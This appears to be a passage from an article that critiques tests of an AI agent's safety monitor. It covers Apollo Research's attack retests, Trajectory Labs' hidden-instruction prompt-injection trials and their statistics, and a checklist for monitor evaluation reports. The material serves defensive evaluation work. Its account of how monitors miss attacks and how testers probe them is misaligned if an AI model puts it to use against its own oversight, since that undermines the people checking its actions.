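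The test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, comes closest to the procedure that Xu, Sun and colleagues recommend. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The published fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% combines the shared and unseen attacks. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks, it would now miss 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 7.8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to unseen attacks. But Anthropic doesn't report the false positive rate after the changes, and some of the gain could have come from flagging more actions of every kind. Anthropic also warns readers not to treat the 7% as the miss rate on real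 traffic.

In another test, the company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. But if the ten runs of each scenario nearly always have the same result, there are effectively only 72 tests, and the rate could be as high as 4%.

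We can also learn little from the zero about how much auto mode contributed, because the monitor had almost nothing to catch. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the newer models with auto mode on might have succeeded more often.

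### What a report should state

- The threat the testers assumed, including what the attacker knew about the monitor and how many attempts it had. Readers can then see whether the simulated attacker was much stronger or weaker than the one they are worried about.
- The validity test, who or what applied it, and how often it was wrong. Without this, harmless trajectories may count as misses or catches, and a judge built on the same model as the monitor may hide the monitor's worst failures.
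- Both denominators: how many trajectories the testers rewrote and how many were still unsafe, with separate counts for misses and catches. These expose an audit that covered only the misses.
- The false positive rate at the same threshold as the detection rate, per action or per trajectory, with an estimate of the base rate in real use. A monitor can raise its detection rate just by flagging more of everything.
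- The search effort, meaning how many kinds of attack the testers tried, how many attempts each trajectory received, and whether the worst result held up on fresh data. A lucky extreme can make the monitor look too weak, and a search that ended early can make it look too strong.
- Whether the test data were new to the monitor and to the people who tuned it, and which version they tested. Otherwise a good score may reflect familiar examples or a threshold fitted to the test.
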